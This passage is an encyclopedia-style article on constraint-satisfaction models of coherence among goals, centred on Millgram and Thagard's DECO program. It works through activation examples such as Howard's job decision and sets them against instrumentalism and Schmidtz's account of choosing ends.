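# Constraint-satisfaction models of coherence among goals

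## Deliberating about goals and the idea of a constraint network

Constraint-satisfaction models of coherence among goals are computer models of how people decide what to do when the things they want do not all fit together. The modeller lists the possible actions and the goals they might serve, and marks which of these help or hinder one another. A program then looks for the best way to divide the list into items to accept and items to reject, and it can reject goals as well as actions. In *Deliberative coherence*, the philosophers Elijah Millgram and Paul Thagard (1996) argued that choosing the right plan is often choosing the more coherent plan, and they described a program, DECO, that identifies the more coherent plan.

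### Goals that cannot all be met

Their stock example is Howard, a decision theorist who doesn't know whether to accept a job offer from Harvard. His friend Ernest, a philosopher, points out that Howard is one of the world's experts on decisions and suggests that he draw the decision tree, fill in the probabilities and pick the option with the highest expected utility. Howard is annoyed and replies that this is a serious decision.

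The joke has a point. Howard has several final goals, things he wants for their own sake. He wants to advance the scientific understanding of decision making, and he wants his family and himself to be happy. Moving would bring prestige, a better salary and some excitement, but staying would be more comfortable for everyone. A decision tree multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, but in modern decision theory a utility is only a numerical summary of what a person prefers. If Howard does not know how to weigh a settled family against a livelier department, he has no utilities to enter in the tree. A decision theorist could help by asking him to make simpler choices and inferring his utilities from his answers, though this is less useful if he is still trying to work out his ranking than if he already has one and hasn't noticed it.

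Ernest's advice rests on a view of practical reasoning that many philosophers hold. Christoph Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines instrumentalism as the view that people can be more or less rational in choosing means, but that the ends those means serve can't be judged in this way. He makes an exception for cases where the extent to which we attain our ends is at stake, which allows an instrumentalist to advise Howard. A similar theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* calls the Subjective Desire-Based Theory, holds that people ought to do whatever would, given their beliefs, best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires taken as a whole. On this theory, Howard should pursue the mix of goals that gives him most of what he most wants, and stop pursuing the rest.

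An instrumentalist cannot criticize Howard's final goals or how strongly he holds them, because an instrumentalist takes both as given. If Howard takes the job and still wants the quiet life just as much as before, he has not got everything he wanted, but on this view he has made no mistake.

### Deliberating about ends

Philosophers usually trace the idea that people deliberate only about means to Aristotle. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai rejected it in a 1962 paper, *Deliberation is of Ends*. In his view, people have many goals, some in harmony and others in conflict, and much of making up their minds is deciding which ones to stand by. He thought nobody reasons down from one supreme end such as happiness or pleasure. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, a recent essay on the same dispute, credits Kolnai with the stronger view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Millgram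 and Thagard need only the weaker claim that people sometimes revise their goals by deliberating, and can do so well or badly.

Even Aristotle may not have ruled out deliberation about ends. Henry Richardson's 1986 dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, draws from Aristotle's ethics an account in which people deliberate by making vague ends specific, looking for what fits with everything else they hold. The theory therefore relies heavily on the notion of fit. Richardson then extends the account to ultimate ends and, using Kant's ethics as the test, argues that it works for ends Aristotle would not have recognised.

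Howard's goals conflict because of his circumstances. With a different employer or a more adventurous family, he could have had both comfort and excitement. Oedipus has a harder sort of conflict, because his two desires are directly incompatible. He wants to be married to Jocasta, and he wants not to be married to his mother. He holds both desires comfortably for years, until he learns that Jocasta is his mother. No change of circumstances could now satisfy both desires, because being married to Jocasta is being married to his mother.

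Suppose he drops the intention to stay married but leaves his desires as they were. That might be a good answer in Howard's case. It doesn't seem to be enough for Oedipus, because he would still want the marriage, knowing what it is, and most readers will feel that the discovery should have changed his desire as well as his plan. Millgram defended the general point in his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, arguing that people who find out what they have been wanting may discover that their desires clash, and that reason can then require them to revise those desires.

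An instrumentalist can reply that Oedipus leaves Jocasta because his horror of incest is far stronger than his attachment to her, and that any longing that survives is a misfortune, not an error of reasoning. The example is also loaded, because incest is dreadful enough that we would condemn the longing whatever else Oedipus wanted. In a milder case, a woman wants to dine at the oldest restaurant in town and wants never to eat anywhere her former business partner owns, then discovers that he owns the oldest restaurant. She should eat elsewhere, but it is much less clear that she must also stop wanting to go. Someone who thinks Oedipus must give up his longing but the woman need not give up hers is probably reacting to incest rather than to incompatibility.

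Philosophers call the two sorts of fault failures of structural and substantive rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives standard examples of both. *Structural rationality* requires a person's attitudes to fit together, whatever their content. Someone fails this requirement if they intend to shop for groceries today and believe that this means getting on the bike now, but do not intend to get on the bike now. The combination is faulty whether or not the shopping is worth doing. *Substantive rationality* requires attitudes to respond to what there is reason to want, believe or do. Someone who intends to bet their life savings on a horse race fails this requirement, even if the plan fits with all their other attitudes. Some philosophers dispute the distinction or try to reduce one side of it to the other, but it is clear enough to work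 with. Which of the two requirements a coherence model captures is contested.

### What makes one set more coherent than another

The grocery shopper's problem is easy to diagnose because the clash is all-or-nothing and involves only three attitudes. Howard has to fit together a dozen things, most of which give him reasons on both sides. Telling him to choose the more coherent set doesn't help unless someone explains how to compare two sets. Millgram and Thagard complained that their fellow philosophers had relied on the word "coherence" without saying what makes one set of attitudes more coherent than another.

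The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a case in which it is unclear whether a new intention makes someone more coherent. A man's strongest desire is for health, but out of habit he intends to smoke, and he believes that to do so he must light up. If he now forms the intention to light up, he becomes more coherent locally, because his two intentions fit together. But he would be more coherent overall if he had neither intention. Whether the new intention makes him more coherent depends on how much each agreement and each clash should count, and on whether we may reconsider the habit as well as the lighting up.

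Millgram and Thagard's remedy was to insist on a computational account. Someone writing a program cannot rely on a metaphor and has to specify what the items are, which of them are related, how strongly, and how to compute a verdict from them.

### Units, links and settling

In this problem, the *elements* are actions and goals. A *positive constraint* links two elements that belong together, such as taking the job and gaining prestige. It is satisfied when a person accepts both or rejects both. A *negative constraint* links two elements that exclude or hamper each other, such as taking the job and staying put. It is satisfied when a person accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight. A person usually cannot satisfy every constraint, so the task is to maximize the total weight of the constraints satisfied.

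Thagard's programs do this with a connectionist network, a system of many simple connected parts loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each element has one node, or *unit*. Each constraint becomes a *link* between two units, with a positive or negative weight, and influence runs along it in both directions. Each unit has a current value between -1 and 1, called its *activation*. An element counts as accepted if its unit's activation is above zero and rejected if it is below zero.

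A simplified version of Howard's problem has three units. "Prestige" stands for a goal, and its activation is fixed at 1. A positive link joins it to "move", and a negative link joins "move" to "stay". Both options start at zero. In the first round "move" gains a little activation from "prestige", while "stay" gains none because "move", its only neighbour, was still at zero. In the second round "move" rises again, and "stay" falls below zero because "move" is now active. From the third round on, "stay" also raises "move", because a negative activation passing through a negative link gives a positive input. Each option loses a small fraction of its activation every round, and its activation becomes harder to change as it nears its limit. The changes shrink until they are too small to matter. This repeated updating is called *settling*, and the weights stay the same throughout.

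With Thagard's default settings (0.04 for positive links, -0.06 for negative ones, a loss of 5 per cent a round), "move" settles at about 0.56 and "stay" at about -0.40. Without "stay" in the network, "move" settles at about 0.44. This way of computing therefore gives an option a higher value when it has a losing rival, which would not happen if the merits of each option were added up separately.

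The goal's activation was fixed in this example. If "prestige" is free to change, the link between the goal and the action carries activation in both directions, and the goal's final activation depends partly on the activation of the actions that serve it and of any other goals it competes with. Such a network can therefore revise goals and choose actions in a single process.

### ECHO, a model from the theory of science

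Thagard built this machinery for scientific reasoning rather than decisions, in a program called ECHO that models how scientists choose between competing theories. Millgram and Thagard based DECO on ECHO.

ECHO's elements are propositions, which can be hypotheses or reports of evidence. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, lists the rules for turning a scientific dispute into a network. If a hypothesis explains a piece of evidence, the two cohere, and the program puts a positive link between them. Hypotheses that jointly explain something also cohere with each other, but the more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker all its links become, which builds in a preference for simple theories. Analogies between explanations add more positive links. Contradictory propositions get a negative link. Hypotheses that compete to explain the same thing also get one,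 unless some explanatory connection joins them. In Thagard's example, either a meteorite or a fall in sea level might have killed the dinosaurs. These hypotheses don't contradict each other, but scientists generally treat them as rivals, and the program puts a negative link between them.

The remaining ingredient is data priority, Thagard's term for the idea that propositions describing the results of observation have some acceptability of their own. In the network, every piece of evidence has a positive link to a special evidence unit whose activation is always 1. Activation spreads from there to the evidence, then to the hypotheses that explain the evidence, then to any deeper hypotheses that explain those. Suppose the meteorite explains both the extinction and an odd layer of metal in rocks of the right age, while the fall in sea level explains only the extinction. The meteorite unit then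 receives activation from two pieces of evidence and the sea-level unit from only one, and the negative link between the two units widens the gap in their activation.

This arrangement favors evidence but doesn't guarantee its acceptance. An observation report can be rejected if it coheres only with hypotheses that themselves cohere poorly with the rest of the network. Scientists do this when they dismiss a reading as the product of a faulty instrument.

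There is no proof that such a network will settle. Activation can oscillate indefinitely without producing a verdict. Thagard's confidence rests on experiments. For most of his major examples he made 1,000 runs with different values for excitation, inhibition and decay, and found that the program behaved well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition. Across 15 applications, larger networks did not need more rounds of updating than small ones. These results are good evidence of stability, but showing that the verdicts are correct would require an independent standard for which theory deserved to win.

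DECO adapts ECHO by replacing hypotheses with actions and subgoals, and evidence with final goals. In DECO an action helps to achieve a goal, as one proposition explains another in ECHO. Inference to the best explanation becomes what Millgram and Thagard call inference to the best plan. They also use the comparison to answer instrumentalism. If final goals are like evidence, they carry weight on their own, but a person can still give them up when they conflict with too much else.

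The analogy between final goals and observations is weakest on the most important point, which is whether their priority is justified. Thagard can justify giving observations priority because experience has taught us that they are very likely to be true. Final goals have no comparable track record. Their priority may come from biological need, indoctrination or comparing oneself with the neighbours. Any of these would explain why Howard cares about prestige, but none shows that he is right to care about it.

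## The six principles of deliberative coherence and the DECO program

ECHO's rules cover hypotheses and evidence. To apply the same method to a decision like Howard's, a modeller needs rules for linking actions and goals. Millgram and Thagard proposed six, which Thagard (2001) restates in *How to Make Decisions* while discussing how students might choose a course or a career.

### The principles

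Under *symmetry*, coherence is mutual, so if taking the job coheres with gaining prestige, then gaining prestige coheres with taking the job. Help usually goes in only one direction, since the job would bring Howard prestige but prestige would not bring him the job. The model ignores this direction when it turns help into coherence. One disputed result is that an action can support the goal it serves.

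*Facilitation* supplies the positive constraints. When several actions together help to achieve a goal, each action coheres with the goal and with every other action in the group. Suppose Howard thinks the best way to advance the science of decision making is to found an institute. He would have to set it up, find the money and find offices, and doing one of these without the others would achieve nothing. The positive constraints among these actions make it likely that he will accept them all or reject them all.

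Something can also be both an action and a goal in the same plan. Moving to Harvard might make it possible to found the institute, so founding it is a goal of the move. It is also an action that would increase scientific understanding. The theory therefore does not sharply distinguish actions from goals.

Facilitation also includes a preference for plans with fewer actions. The more actions a goal requires, the more weakly they cohere with it and with each other. Thagard builds the same preference for simplicity into ECHO, his model of explanation, by making coherence inversely proportional to the number of propositions used. If we apply this rule to plans, the links for three jointly necessary actions are each a third as strong as the link for a single sufficient action.

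This is a crude measure of simplicity. The number of actions in a plan depends on how finely the plan is described. Getting to the airport can count as one action or as three: finding the bus stop, waiting, and paying the fare. The rule also doesn't account for effort, so a plan to make three phone calls counts as more complicated than a plan with the single action of selling the house.

*Incompatibility* supplies the negative constraints. Two elements are strongly incoherent if nobody could do or achieve both, such as being in New York and London at the same time. They are weakly incoherent if combining them is difficult but possible, such as having a life that is both comfortable and exciting.

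All of these constraints hold between pairs, which causes trouble when a conflict involves three things. Someone considering three holidays, for example, may have enough money for any two but not all three. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, acknowledge that their general account of coherence can't handle such cases, and add that constraints on more than two elements are very difficult to compute with. A modeller could put a weak negative constraint between each pair of holidays, but this would also count against choosing two, which the person can afford.

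*Goal priority* allows some goals to be desirable for reasons unrelated to coherence. Priority affects how much a goal counts at the start, but the other elements can still reduce its influence. For example, an ascetic may need food and sex as much as anyone else, but these needs may affect his decisions less once he adopts spiritual goals that conflict with them.

*Judgment* makes facilitation depend partly on which factual beliefs are reasonable. Howard may think that a more prestigious university would make him happier. If he then finds that the people he knows at the most prestigious places are no happier than the rest, he should doubt that moving facilitates happiness. Which beliefs are reasonable is a question for the theory of explanatory coherence that Thagard built into ECHO.

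The last principle, *decision*, is that people should choose by assessing the overall coherence of a set of actions and goals. Howard evaluates the move together with what he would gain by it and the importance he would attach to those gains.

### What goes into DECO

DECO turns these principles into a network from four kinds of input statement.

| Statement | What DECO builds |
|---|---|
| *goal*, with an optional priority between 0 and 1 | A unit for the goal. If the goal has a priority, also a positive link to the special unit, with a weight proportional to the priority |
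| *action* | A unit for the action |
| *facilitate*, with two elements and a degree between 0 and 1 | A positive link between the two units, with a weight proportional to the degree |
| *incompatible*, with two elements and a degree between 0 and 1 | A negative link between the two units, with a weight proportional to the degree |

DECO links goals with priority to the special unit, whose activation stays at 1, just as ECHO links observations to its evidence unit. Every other unit in DECO starts at 0.

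The modeller has to tell DECO that moving to Harvard would raise Howard's salary, and estimate how much the move would help. The principle of judgment therefore operates outside the network in simple cases. If Howard comes to doubt that prestigious universities make people happy, the modeller has to lower the degree in the relevant statement.

The program then updates all the units in rounds. It begins by computing each unit's *net input*, multiplying the activation of each neighbour by the weight of the link and adding up the results. Thagard and Verbeurgt's paper gives the rule that turns net input into a new activation. If *a* is the unit's present activation, *net* its net input and *d* the decay, then:

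- when *net* is above zero, new *a* = *a*(1 − *d*) + *net*(1 − *a*)
- otherwise, new *a* = *a*(1 − *d*) + *net*(*a* + 1)

The first term is the activation the unit keeps after decay, which is 95 per cent when *d* is 0.05. The second term is the input from its neighbours, scaled by how far the unit is from the limit the input pushes it towards, so the same positive input adds only a tenth as much to a unit at 0.9 as to a unit at 0.

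### Three rounds by hand

For example, a network might have one goal, G, and two rival actions, A and B. Links of 0.1 join the special unit to G and G to A, and a link of −0.1 joins A to B.

| Round | G | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.258 | 0.028 | −0.001 |

In round 1, G receives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the special unit. Because G starts at 0, decay takes nothing away and the input is not scaled down, so its activation rises to 0.1. A and B do not change, because their neighbours were all at 0.

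In round 2, G receives 0.1 again. It keeps 0.095 of its earlier activation and gains 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which brings it to 0.185. A receives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from G and rises to 0.01. B stays at 0 because the program updates all units at once, using A's value from the previous round.

In round 3, G receives 0.1 from the special unit and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 from A. It keeps 0.176 and gains 0.101 × 0.815 = 0.082, which makes 0.258. A receives 0.0185 from G and reaches 0.028. B receives its first input, −0.1 × 0.01 = −0.001, and falls just below zero.

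All the links are symmetrical, but activation reaches the goal (G) first, then the action (A), then the rival. By round 3, G has gained 0.1 a round from the special unit and only 0.001 from A. In DECO, goals with priority therefore influence actions much more than actions influence them, at least early on.

If the rounds continue, G settles at about 0.78, A at 0.73 and B at −0.59. We can calculate such values without running the program. A unit with positive input stops changing when its gain equals its loss, so *net*(1 − *a*) = *d* × *a*, which gives *a* = *net* / (*net* + *d*). With decay at 0.05, a net input of 0.05 holds a unit at 0.5, 0.10 holds it at 0.67, and 0.15 holds it at 0.75. Each further piece of support adds less than the one before, whereas in a sum of merits the third would add as much as the first.

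The same formula shows how the preference for fewer actions works. Suppose a goal has a priority link of 0.04, and a single action, also linked to the goal at 0.04, can achieve it. The action settles at about 0.29. If the goal needs three actions, each has links of about 0.013 to the goal and to the other two, and each settles at about 0.19. The three actions support each other, but not enough to make up for their weaker links to the goal, so the one-step plan would start with an advantage if the two plans competed.

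### Howard's decision in the program

Howard's network has eleven units besides the special one. Three stand for final goals, each with a priority of 1: increasing scientific understanding, keeping his family happy and keeping himself happy. Six stand for goals with no priority of their own: comfort for himself, comfort for his family, prestige, salary, excitement and an intellectual environment. The last two stand for actions, moving to the new job and rejecting the offer.

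Moving facilitates prestige, salary, excitement and the intellectual environment. Rejecting the offer facilitates Howard's comfort and his family's. The intellectual environment facilitates scientific understanding, which in turn facilitates Howard's prestige and excitement. His comfort, prestige, salary and excitement facilitate his happiness, and his family's comfort facilitates theirs. His happiness and his family's also facilitate each other. Every facilitation has degree 1. The two actions are incompatible to degree 1, and Howard's comfort and excitement are incompatible to degree 0.5.

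Millgram and Thagard found that DECO accepts the move and rejects staying put. Howard's own comfort ranks much lower than most of his other goals because it conflicts with excitement, which has more support. The choice reverses if the two kinds of comfort are also given priority.

We can calculate approximate values for every unit, using ECHO's default weights of 0.04 and −0.06, a decay of 0.05 and priority links of 0.04.

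| Element | Settled activation |
|---|---|
| Own happiness | 0.72 |
| Move to new job | 0.71 |
| Scientific understanding | 0.69 |
| Excitement | 0.64 |
| Prestige | 0.63 |
| Family's happiness | 0.59 |
| Salary | 0.53 |
| Intellectual environment | 0.53 |
| Family's comfort | 0.08 |
| Own comfort | −0.16 |
| Reject job offer | −0.48 |

The three final goals start with equal priority but end with different activations. Millgram and Thagard interpret a goal's settled activation as its importance after deliberation, so Howard's own happiness now counts for more than his family's. This is a surprising conclusion to draw from such a small network. His family's happiness ranks last of the three because only two other listed elements connect to it, and one of those is a comfort that is barely accepted. The modeller left out a link from salary to the family's happiness, although families also value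 money, and including it would have raised that goal's activation.

The actions have the same problem. Millgram and Thagard entered a facilitation only where one action clearly served a goal better than the other did. They preferred this to inventing precise figures, and they argue that the pattern of relations matters more than the numbers, since people rarely know exactly how much an action will contribute to a goal. That seems right about people, but leaving out a link still sets the degree of facilitation to zero, even though Howard, for example, could presumably stay where he is and still have a salary.

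### Whether addition would do

Counting goals gives the same advice as the network. Each of the six lesser goals directly serves exactly one final goal, and everything has the same weight. Moving serves four of the lesser goals and rejecting the offer serves two, so the count favours moving.

Choosing the action that best serves a weighted list of goals is a simple version of what textbooks on decision making recommend. Thagard describes a six-step procedure from the management scholar Max Bazerman. The decision maker defines the problem, lists the criteria, weights them, lists the alternatives, rates each alternative on each criterion, and then multiplies each rating by its criterion's weight and adds up the results for each alternative. If DECO does only this, it is a roundabout way of calculating Bazerman's weighted sums.

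Millgram and Thagard anticipated the objection and answered that addition takes the value of the goals as given, whereas DECO evaluates both actions and goals as it assembles them into a package. Thagard's example is a group of students planning their weekend. At first they think they most want to have fun. Then they realize that having fun conflicts with studying for an important exam and with saving for next term's tuition, and they decide that fun isn't so important after all.

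The network can reject even a goal with full priority. If fun, studying and saving each have a priority link of 0.04, and a link of −0.06 connects fun to each of the others, studying and saving settle at about 0.55 and fun at about −0.34. The special unit supports fun throughout, but the other two goals together inhibit it more strongly. Guarini's *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning* makes the same observation about the evidence units in ECHO.

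So DECO, unlike a weighted sum, does produce a new value for each goal, but it's less clear what that value means. The students' low score for fun might mean that they have stopped caring about it, or only that they won't have any this weekend. We could get the second fact from a weighted sum too, by listing the goals that the winning plan fails to serve. Settling changes the network's activations but leaves its weights the same, so if the students run the same network next Friday, fun will have the same priority as before.

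Howard's case does not help much here, because none of his final goals is rejected. The only goal that falls below zero is his own comfort, which mattered in the model only because it would make him happy. An instrumentalist does not object to giving up a means to happiness when better means are available.

The philosopher Clark Glymour made a similar complaint about ECHO in 1992 and suggested that a few simple equations could replace it. Thagard tried Glymour's proposal and found that it gave unacceptable results, such as accepting some propositions of Ptolemy's astronomy over those of Copernicus. Thagard and Verbeurgt add that finding the most coherent division is computationally hard in general, so a simple formula is unlikely to exist. This is a good reason to doubt that addition could replace every network of this kind, but it does not show that a decision as small as Howard's, with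 only 2,048 possible divisions, needs a network.

### Two plans that serve equally many goals

Millgram and Thagard hold that the right plan is often the more coherent one. Testing that claim against simple addition requires a case where adding up the goals gives a tie but the network still selects one plan. Suppose someone has two errands in each of two towns but only has time to visit one town. Each errand serves a different goal, and all four goals have equal priority, so the two plans tie on addition.

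In the network, each errand is incompatible with both errands in the other town. At the default weights, all four errands settle at an activation of about 0.11. The network therefore favors neither town and weakly accepts all four errands, even though nobody could do them all in one day.

Now suppose that two of the errands are next door to each other, so that doing one makes the other easier. This adds a single link of 0.04. Those two errands now settle at about 0.71, and the two in the other town at about −0.60. The goals also settle at different values, 0.58 for those of the winning plan and 0.24 for those of the losing plan, although all four had the same priority.

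The connected plan may be only slightly better, because the negative links exaggerate small differences. If the extra link has only a tenth of its strength, the result is still about 0.65 to −0.58. As soon as one pair of errands is slightly ahead, it pushes the other pair down, which pushes the leading pair further up. A person who could save ten minutes by parking once and a person who could save one minute would get nearly the same output from the program.

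A decision theorist need not treat the two plans as tied. Expected utility depends on how much a person values whole outcomes and how likely each outcome is, and an outcome includes the time spent in traffic as well as the completed errands. Suppose each errand is worth 10 and each stop subtracts 2 for the time and trouble. The connected plan, with one stop, is worth 20 − 2 = 18, and the plan with two stops is worth 20 − 4 = 16, so the connected plan is better by 2.

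Connected errands may also be more likely to get done. If the second shop in the unconnected plan might close before the person can drive there, the decision theorist multiplies the value of that errand by the probability of arriving in time. With a probability of 0.8, the errand is worth 8 instead of 10, and the value of the unconnected plan falls to 14. The plans tie only if the utility calculation counts priority goals and ignores time, cost and risk, which decision theory does not require.

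DECO treats probability more crudely than the theory it is supposed to improve on. Its *facilitate* statement has a single number for degree. A degree of 0.5 might mean that an action has an even chance of achieving the goal, or that it is certain to achieve half of it. The difference can matter a great deal, because half of a goal, such as a half-built bridge, may not be worth half as much as the whole, and because a risk-averse person will care whether the outcome is certain.

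A defender of DECO could remove the savings from the example, so that the two plans take the same time, cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, but one still forms a more unified day. If the person cares about having a unified day, a decision theorist can include that in the value of the outcome, and the connected plan again ranks higher. If the person doesn't care, a tie seems correct. It's hard to see why someone should prefer a plan for its connections if they save nothing, make nothing more likely and give no pleasure.

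This answer somewhat weakens decision theory, since a theory that can add any preference to its utilities can accommodate any choice. Millgram and Thagard think this makes utility useless as an explanation. For early theorists such as Bentham, utility was an experience, and someone could prefer one thing to another because it gave more of that experience. Economists of the 1930s and 1940s redefined utility as a summary of preferences inferred from observed choices. Under that definition, saying that Howard prefers Harvard because it has more utility for him only repeats that he prefers it.

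DECO is meant to explain Howard's preference for the move by how it fits with prestige, excitement and his other goals. The modeller can remove a link and see whether he would still prefer it. This is an advantage over a bare list of utilities, but less of one over Bazerman's procedure, which also derives the choice from the person's goals and can be tested in the same way, by deleting a criterion and recalculating the sum.

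Thagard also points to a psychological difference. People do Bazerman's calculation consciously, on paper, where others can check it. If the brain maximizes coherence roughly as DECO does, the process is unconscious, and the person is aware only of the result, a sense that one action is the thing to do. This may describe many decisions better than a table of ratings does. But two people can reach the same decision through different mental processes, so only experiments could show whether people weigh their goals as the network does.

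Millgram and Thagard did not claim to have replaced decision theory. Its best-known empirical problem is that people's preferences don't always obey its axioms. For example, someone may prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. Millgram and Thagard had rough simulations of such cycles but had not yet shown that DECO could account for departures from the axioms in general. They also had not explained in detail where a person's goals and facilitation relations come from.

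## How means can lend support to goals

Almost everyone accepts that if Howard wants prestige and moving to Harvard would bring it, his wish for prestige counts in favour of moving. The symmetry principle adds that the move also counts in favour of the wish, so prestige becomes a more acceptable goal once he has a good way of getting it. Millgram and Thagard defend this less by argument than by describing people who seem to choose their goals sensibly in this way.

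### Goals that fit what someone already does

Someone who likes running goes out every day, and then decides to train for a marathon. Her daily runs will help her finish it, but she didn't take up running for that reason; she already had the means and chose a goal they would serve.

The network reproduces this easily. Suppose daily running has a priority link of 0.04 and a link of 0.04 to a marathon goal that has no priority. Running would settle at an activation of 0.44 by itself. With the marathon goal in the network, running rises to 0.51 and the marathon goal settles at 0.29. DECO therefore accepts a goal whose only support comes from an action that would serve it, and the goal raises the action's activation in turn.

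According to Millgram and Thagard, adopting a goal like this makes no sense to an instrumentalist. That seems too quick, because the marathon may be a means to something the runner already wanted, such as testing herself or enjoying her training more with a date to aim at. Millgram and Thagard add that people have a deep need for goals that give their lives purpose and unity, but a goal that meets a need is a means in the ordinary sense. The example supports symmetry only if the runner would get nothing from the marathon, and then it is hard to see why she should enter.

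In one example, a student notices that he is only two courses short of a second major and decides to complete it. An instrumentalist would say that the second major now requires little extra work, so if the student had any use for it, taking the two courses may be worthwhile.

DECO explains this differently. Suppose the major requires ten courses and the student has taken eight. The rule that weakens links as the number of actions grows makes each link 0.004. If we fix the completed courses at 1, the major and the two remaining courses all settle at about 0.41, even though the major has no priority. A second student's college offers the same qualification for only two courses, and he has taken neither. His network has no source of activation, so everything stays at zero. Both students have the same work left for the same reward, but DECO recommends the major only to the one who has already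 taken eight courses.

This looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something because of what one has already put into it. The eight courses are over, and he keeps what he learned from them whether or not he gets the certificate. The courses may be evidence that he enjoys the subject, which would be a good reason to go on, but the network contains nothing about enjoyment.

### Bringing in a goal to reconcile two others

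An academic wants to teach well and excel at research but doesn't have time for both. She decides to write a book based on a course she often teaches. The book would help her reputation as a researcher, and writing it would draw on her teaching and improve it.

If teaching and research each have priority links of 0.04, and a link of −0.03 represents their partial conflict, both settle at about 0.37. Adding the book, with a link of 0.04 to each, raises both to about 0.46. The book settles at 0.43, even though it has no priority of its own. Millgram and Thagard take such cases to show that a new goal can make a system of goals more coherent.

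The example is persuasive because an hour spent on the book counts towards both teaching and research, so the two goals compete less for her time. The network doesn't represent this, because the link between teaching and research is still −0.03 and the book only adds enough support to outweigh it. The network would give the same values if the book took up all her evenings and the two goals competed as much as before. A modeller could correct this by weakening the negative link, but would first have to work out how the book affects her week.

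Somebody also has to think of the book before DECO can evaluate it, because DECO cannot add goals to its list, just as ECHO compares hypotheses but does not discover them. This limits what the example can show about deliberation, since most of the academic's good sense lay in having the idea. Once she has thought of a project that serves both her main goals, an instrumentalist will recommend it too.

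Millgram and Thagard's other example of this sort is the conflict between career and family. A successful career brings in income and makes the worker happier, and both may make the family happier. Time with the family is good recreation, which improves work. Millgram and Thagard think an instrumentalist would find this hopelessly circular. But someone can want a thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. If a man wants both a career and a happy family for their own sakes, an instrumentalist can regard it as good luck that each helps the other.

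### Support that runs in a circle

A harder case for the instrumentalist is a person who wants to survive and gets a job so she can buy food. She enjoys the job so much that she now wants to survive in order to keep doing it. Survival began as the goal that food and the job served, and it has become a means to doing the job.

Symmetric links allow goals to support each other in a circle, and this support can continue after the priority that started it is removed. Suppose survival has a priority link of 0.04, and links of 0.04 join survival, food and the job in a ring. Survival settles at about 0.61 and the other two at 0.46. If we then cut the priority link, which represents the original instinct, and let the updating continue, all three fall to about 0.38 and stay there because each goal still gets enough support from its neighbours.

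The three units keep each other active after we cut the link, but this doesn't show that the goals they represent are worth pursuing. If the units had been negative when we cut the link, they would have settled at −0.38, with the person rejecting survival, food and work, and each rejection supporting the others. The result also depends on the decay rate. In a ring of three, each unit can receive up to 8 per cent of its neighbours' activation in a round and loses 5 per cent of its own. In a pair it can receive only 4 per cent, so two goals that support each other at this strength fade to zero. This difference between rings and pairs has no basis in good reasoning.

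Millgram and Thagard took the circle from the philosopher David Schmidtz, whose own version needs no symmetric links. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) starts with a person who wants to survive simply out of animal instinct. Her will to live is likely to weaken if she has nothing to live for, so she has a reason to find things to live for, such as a career or someone to love. Once she cares about those for their own sake, they give her a new reason to survive.

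Schmidtz thinks the circle is not vicious because it closes only over time and through claims that could turn out to be false, such as the claim that having something to live for helps people survive. He compares the survival instinct to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind, rather than a foundation, which has to keep holding up the building. He concedes that the argument has no starting point for someone with no wish to live, unless another desire, perhaps to avoid boredom, takes its place.

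### Choosing a goal in order to have one

The most useful part of Schmidtz's account explains how anyone could choose a final goal for a reason. If Kate becomes a surgeon for the sake of something else, surgery seems to be only a means, but if she wants it for its own sake, she seems to have no further reason to choose it.

Schmidtz answers by separating the reasons for choosing a goal from the reasons for pursuing it. As a teenager, Kate had no idea what to do with her life but badly wanted to settle on a career. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a *maieutic* end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by acquiring other goals. Kate achieved it by choosing surgery. She still values having a career, but she no longer has to settle on one. She now pursues surgery, and she can pursue it purely for its own sake.

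This gives the marathon runner a good reason, because she wanted something to train for and choosing the marathon gave her that. Schmidtz uses only ordinary reasoning about means, so Millgram and Thagard cannot count such cases as evidence for symmetry. He adds that Kate's choice can be rational because making it served a purpose, but that this doesn't show that surgery is rational to want in itself.

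DECO would have difficulty representing Kate's history. The modeller could link her teenage goal, "settle on a career", to "become a surgeon", but surgery would lose that support once the modeller removed the teenage goal. In Schmidtz's story, the teenage goal disappears because Kate has achieved it, and surgery no longer needs its support. The modeller would then have to give surgery a priority of its own, which is the change the model should explain.

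Schmidtz also says that a new goal is better if it gives its owner a lot to live for, makes use of her talents, and is demanding without being overwhelming. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the satisfaction of doing something well. Even if she owned a fine guitar and had every evening free, these would be poor reasons to make music her life, though on the symmetry principle both would count in favour of that goal.

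Frankfurt (1992), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, begins with the familiar view that a means gets its value from some desirable end outside it. His title suggests that an end can also get value from its means, since people need final ends to have something worthwhile to do. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt imagines a person who could do a great deal of good merely by pressing a button. He says a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity.

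Here the means support the goal because the work is part of what makes the goal worth having. The work matters because it is absorbing, which DECO does not measure. DECO also ranks plans with fewer actions higher, so it would wrongly favor the button.

*The Paradox of the End* draws an awkward consequence from the same reversal. If a goal is valuable because it gives direction to our efforts, then reaching it destroys what made it valuable, and we ought both to try to reach it and to try not to. The runner may well feel flat the morning after her marathon, but she can enter another one. Schmidtz's distinction also removes most of the paradox, because she can choose the race in order to have something to aim at and then, once she is running it, simply want to finish.

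In another passage that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt holds that nobody can ask what their final ends should be unless they already care about some things. Schmidtz agrees that people need a fairly stable starting point, but adds that they can outgrow it, as they outgrow childhood.

### Making a goal more exact

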